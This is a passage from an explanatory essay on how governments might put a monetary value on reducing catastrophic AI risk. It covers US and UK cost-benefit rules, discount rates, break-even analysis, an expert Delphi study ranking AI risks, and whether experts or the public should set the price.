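SoGive recognised that its standard was too weak for important decisions and recommended a survey of funders, charities and experts. Such a survey could avoid a cascade by collecting each respondent's figure before showing them anyone else's. It would also have to ask separately what respondents think a basis point is worth and what it costs, or it would repeat the forum's confusion between the two.

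### Government cost-benefit rules

US federal agencies have had to assess the costs and benefits of their major regulations since 1993, according to Robinson's *Guidance Is Not Enough*. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) gives them instructions for doing so in Circular A-4. The Biden administration replaced the 2003 version in November 2023. The Trump administration moved to rescind the replacement in January 2025, and OMB reinstated the 2003 version the following month, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* (2025). In April, Vought's *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (2025) similarly restored a 1992 version of the guidance on federal spending programmes.

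Under the 2003 circular, agencies may use stated-preference evidence but should prefer evidence from real behaviour, other things being equal. The circular's conditions for surveys resemble the NOAA panel's and include a proper sample of the relevant population. A survey of AI researchers could meet most of these conditions, but an agency that wanted to know what a rule was worth to the country would need to sample the national population.

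The change of circular affects the estimated value of reducing catastrophic risk mainly through discounting. The 2003 version uses rates of 3% and 7%, while the 2023 version used 2% for most purposes. At $10 million a life, saving someone in 30 years is worth $5.5 million today at 2%, $4.1 million at 3% and $1.3 million at 7%. Economists were divided over the 2023 revision as a whole. Kenkel (2025) objected during the consultation that the draft departed from standard cost-benefit analysis in important ways.

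When an agency can't estimate a benefit, the circular suggests a break-even analysis, which calculates how large the benefit would have to be to justify the cost. This suits AI catastrophes well. Suppose a rule on safety inspections would cost $2 billion. Jones's method gives a value of $330 billion per basis point for Americans, so the rule would break even if it removed 0.006 basis points of risk, or about 6 chances in 10 million. A valuation survey could provide a replacement for the $330 billion figure, and AI researchers could say whether a reduction of that size is plausible. Critics could fairly object that nobody can distinguish such a small reduction from none at all, so almost any rule that someone thought might help would pass.

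The Green Book, the British Treasury's guide for departments on appraising spending and regulation, allows stated-preference surveys when neither markets nor people's behaviour reveals a value. British officials already rely on one such survey to value preventing a road death. Their figure of roughly £2 million is derived from a 1990s study in which researchers asked 167 people to trade money against risks of injury and death.

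No AI rule appears to have relied on a monetary value for reducing catastrophic risk, whether from a survey or a calculation, though an obscure example could exist because the analyses behind such rules are scattered across many agencies and countries. Officials might not use even a good estimate. Fraas, Lutter and Viscusi (2026) report in *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism* that the Trump administration has told agencies to repeal or cut back rules according to whether a statute requires them, without regard to costs and benefits.

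### What 272 experts gave governments instead

Officials who want expert opinion on AI risk are more likely to find rankings and probabilities than monetary values. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a June 2026 study by researchers at the University of Queensland and MIT, is among the most detailed sources of this kind. In three rounds between September and November 2025, its 272 experts divided 100 points among five levels of severity for each risk they knew about, first assuming business as usual and then assuming "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" by governments and organisations.

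Of the 18 risks that they gave more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years under business as usual, five stayed above 10% with mitigation:

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe with mitigation |
|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 12% |
| Environmental harm | 12% |
| Inequality and unemployment | 11% |
| Concentration of power | 11% |

The study argues that many frameworks for governing risk would class a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable and would probably require mitigation. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, for example, treats the risk of an industrial accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if it exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year. A 10% chance over five years is about 1 in 48 a year, roughly a hundred times higher, and the study's threshold of a million deaths is 20,000 times the executive's 50. Many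 of the security officials who named an acceptable risk of AI catastrophe would also reject a 10% chance, since the largest group set their limit below 1%.

The comparison is inexact because the study also counts a $100 billion loss as a catastrophe, and a financial crisis of that size need not kill anyone. The experts may also be unusually worried, because some nominated themselves and they rated only risks in their own specialities. The study describes its figures as averages of opinion rather than calibrated frequencies, and treats 10% as a reference level with no special authority.

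The experts didn't estimate the chance of at least one catastrophe, and adding up the risks doesn't give it, since eighteen risks at 10% each would come to 180%. If the risks were independent, the chance would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. But they aren't independent, since a race between AI companies could make several more likely at once. Some also overlap. An AI that helped terrorists to make a biological weapon could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. If every catastrophe fell under the most likely category, the chance of at least one would be that category's 21.5%. The experts' answers are therefore consistent with anything from 21.5% to near certainty.

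An economist can't put a dollar value on the difference between the two scenarios without knowing how bad the catastrophe would be. Mitigation lowered the chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities by about ten percentage points. A ten-point reduction in the chance of losing $100 billion is worth $10 billion, while the same reduction in the chance of a million deaths, valued at $10 million each, is worth $1 trillion.

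The economist would also need to know the cost of mitigation, which the questionnaire left out. The research team kept the scenario brief because it feared that a figure such as a percentage of GDP would influence the answers without meaning much to respondents. Different experts may therefore have imagined different policies. They also had to assume that the measures were cost-effective, so their answers aren't evidence of cost-effectiveness. The team acknowledges that it ranked the risks by perceived danger rather than by the costs and benefits of reducing them, and suggests another Delphi study on which measures would work. To estimate the value of those measures, researchers would also have to state a budget for each one and ask experts whether the reduction in risk would be worth it.

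### Should experts' values or the public's guide policy?

If a survey of AI researchers and a survey of the public gave a government different prices for reducing catastrophic risk, supporters of using the researchers' price could argue that the public's answers are too unstable to use. Changing the examples and answer format has shifted people's estimates of AI risk by a factor of a million, and most people have never thought about what they would lose if AI were delayed. Researchers have at least encountered the subject before. They would also have to carry out many of the measures, and may move to another country if they consider a rule far too expensive.

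Advocates of asking the public can reply that researchers' answers also shift with wording, and that few researchers have thought hard about catastrophe either. On this view, researchers' willingness to cooperate limits policy in practice, as a shortage of inspectors would, but doesn't entitle them to set the country's priorities.

The positive case for asking the public starts with the Delphi study, which found a mismatch between the people most vulnerable to AI and those most responsible for dealing with the risks. Economists speak of moral hazard when those who control a risk don't suffer most of its consequences. A price based on AI researchers' answers would come partly from the people who create the risk, some of whom own shares in the companies concerned.

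There are precedents for asking the people affected. Britain based its value for preventing a road death on the answers of ordinary members of the public, not engineers. According to Devex's *3 ways evidence-minded donors can prioritize their giving*, Open Philanthropy cited a survey in Ghana and Kenya as a reason to place more value on health, because the communities surveyed preferred saving lives to raising incomes.

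The researchers can fairly reply that villagers in Ghana know what illness and poverty are like, whereas a member of the public needs an expert's briefing to value an AI safety rule. Whoever writes the briefing could largely determine the price that person names. To test this, a survey team could have experts who disagree write two briefings and give each to a random half of the sample. If the two halves named similar prices, the objection would be much weaker.

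Governments could also ask experts how much a rule would reduce risk and ask the public how much that reduction is worth. Suppose American households would pay an average of $100 each to remove one basis point of risk. With 130 million households, a basis point is worth $13 billion. If experts expect the $2 billion inspection rule to remove half a basis point, its benefit is $6.5 billion and it passes a cost-benefit test, but it fails if they expect only a tenth of a basis point, which is worth $1.3 billion.

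The experts would still decide the outcome in this example, although nobody asked about their values. An expert who badly wants inspections could raise the estimate from 0.1 to 0.5, and one who fears for a research project could lower it. The agency can make such distortion harder by collecting the experts' estimates before it publishes the public's price, so that they don't know how large a reduction the rule needs in order to pass.
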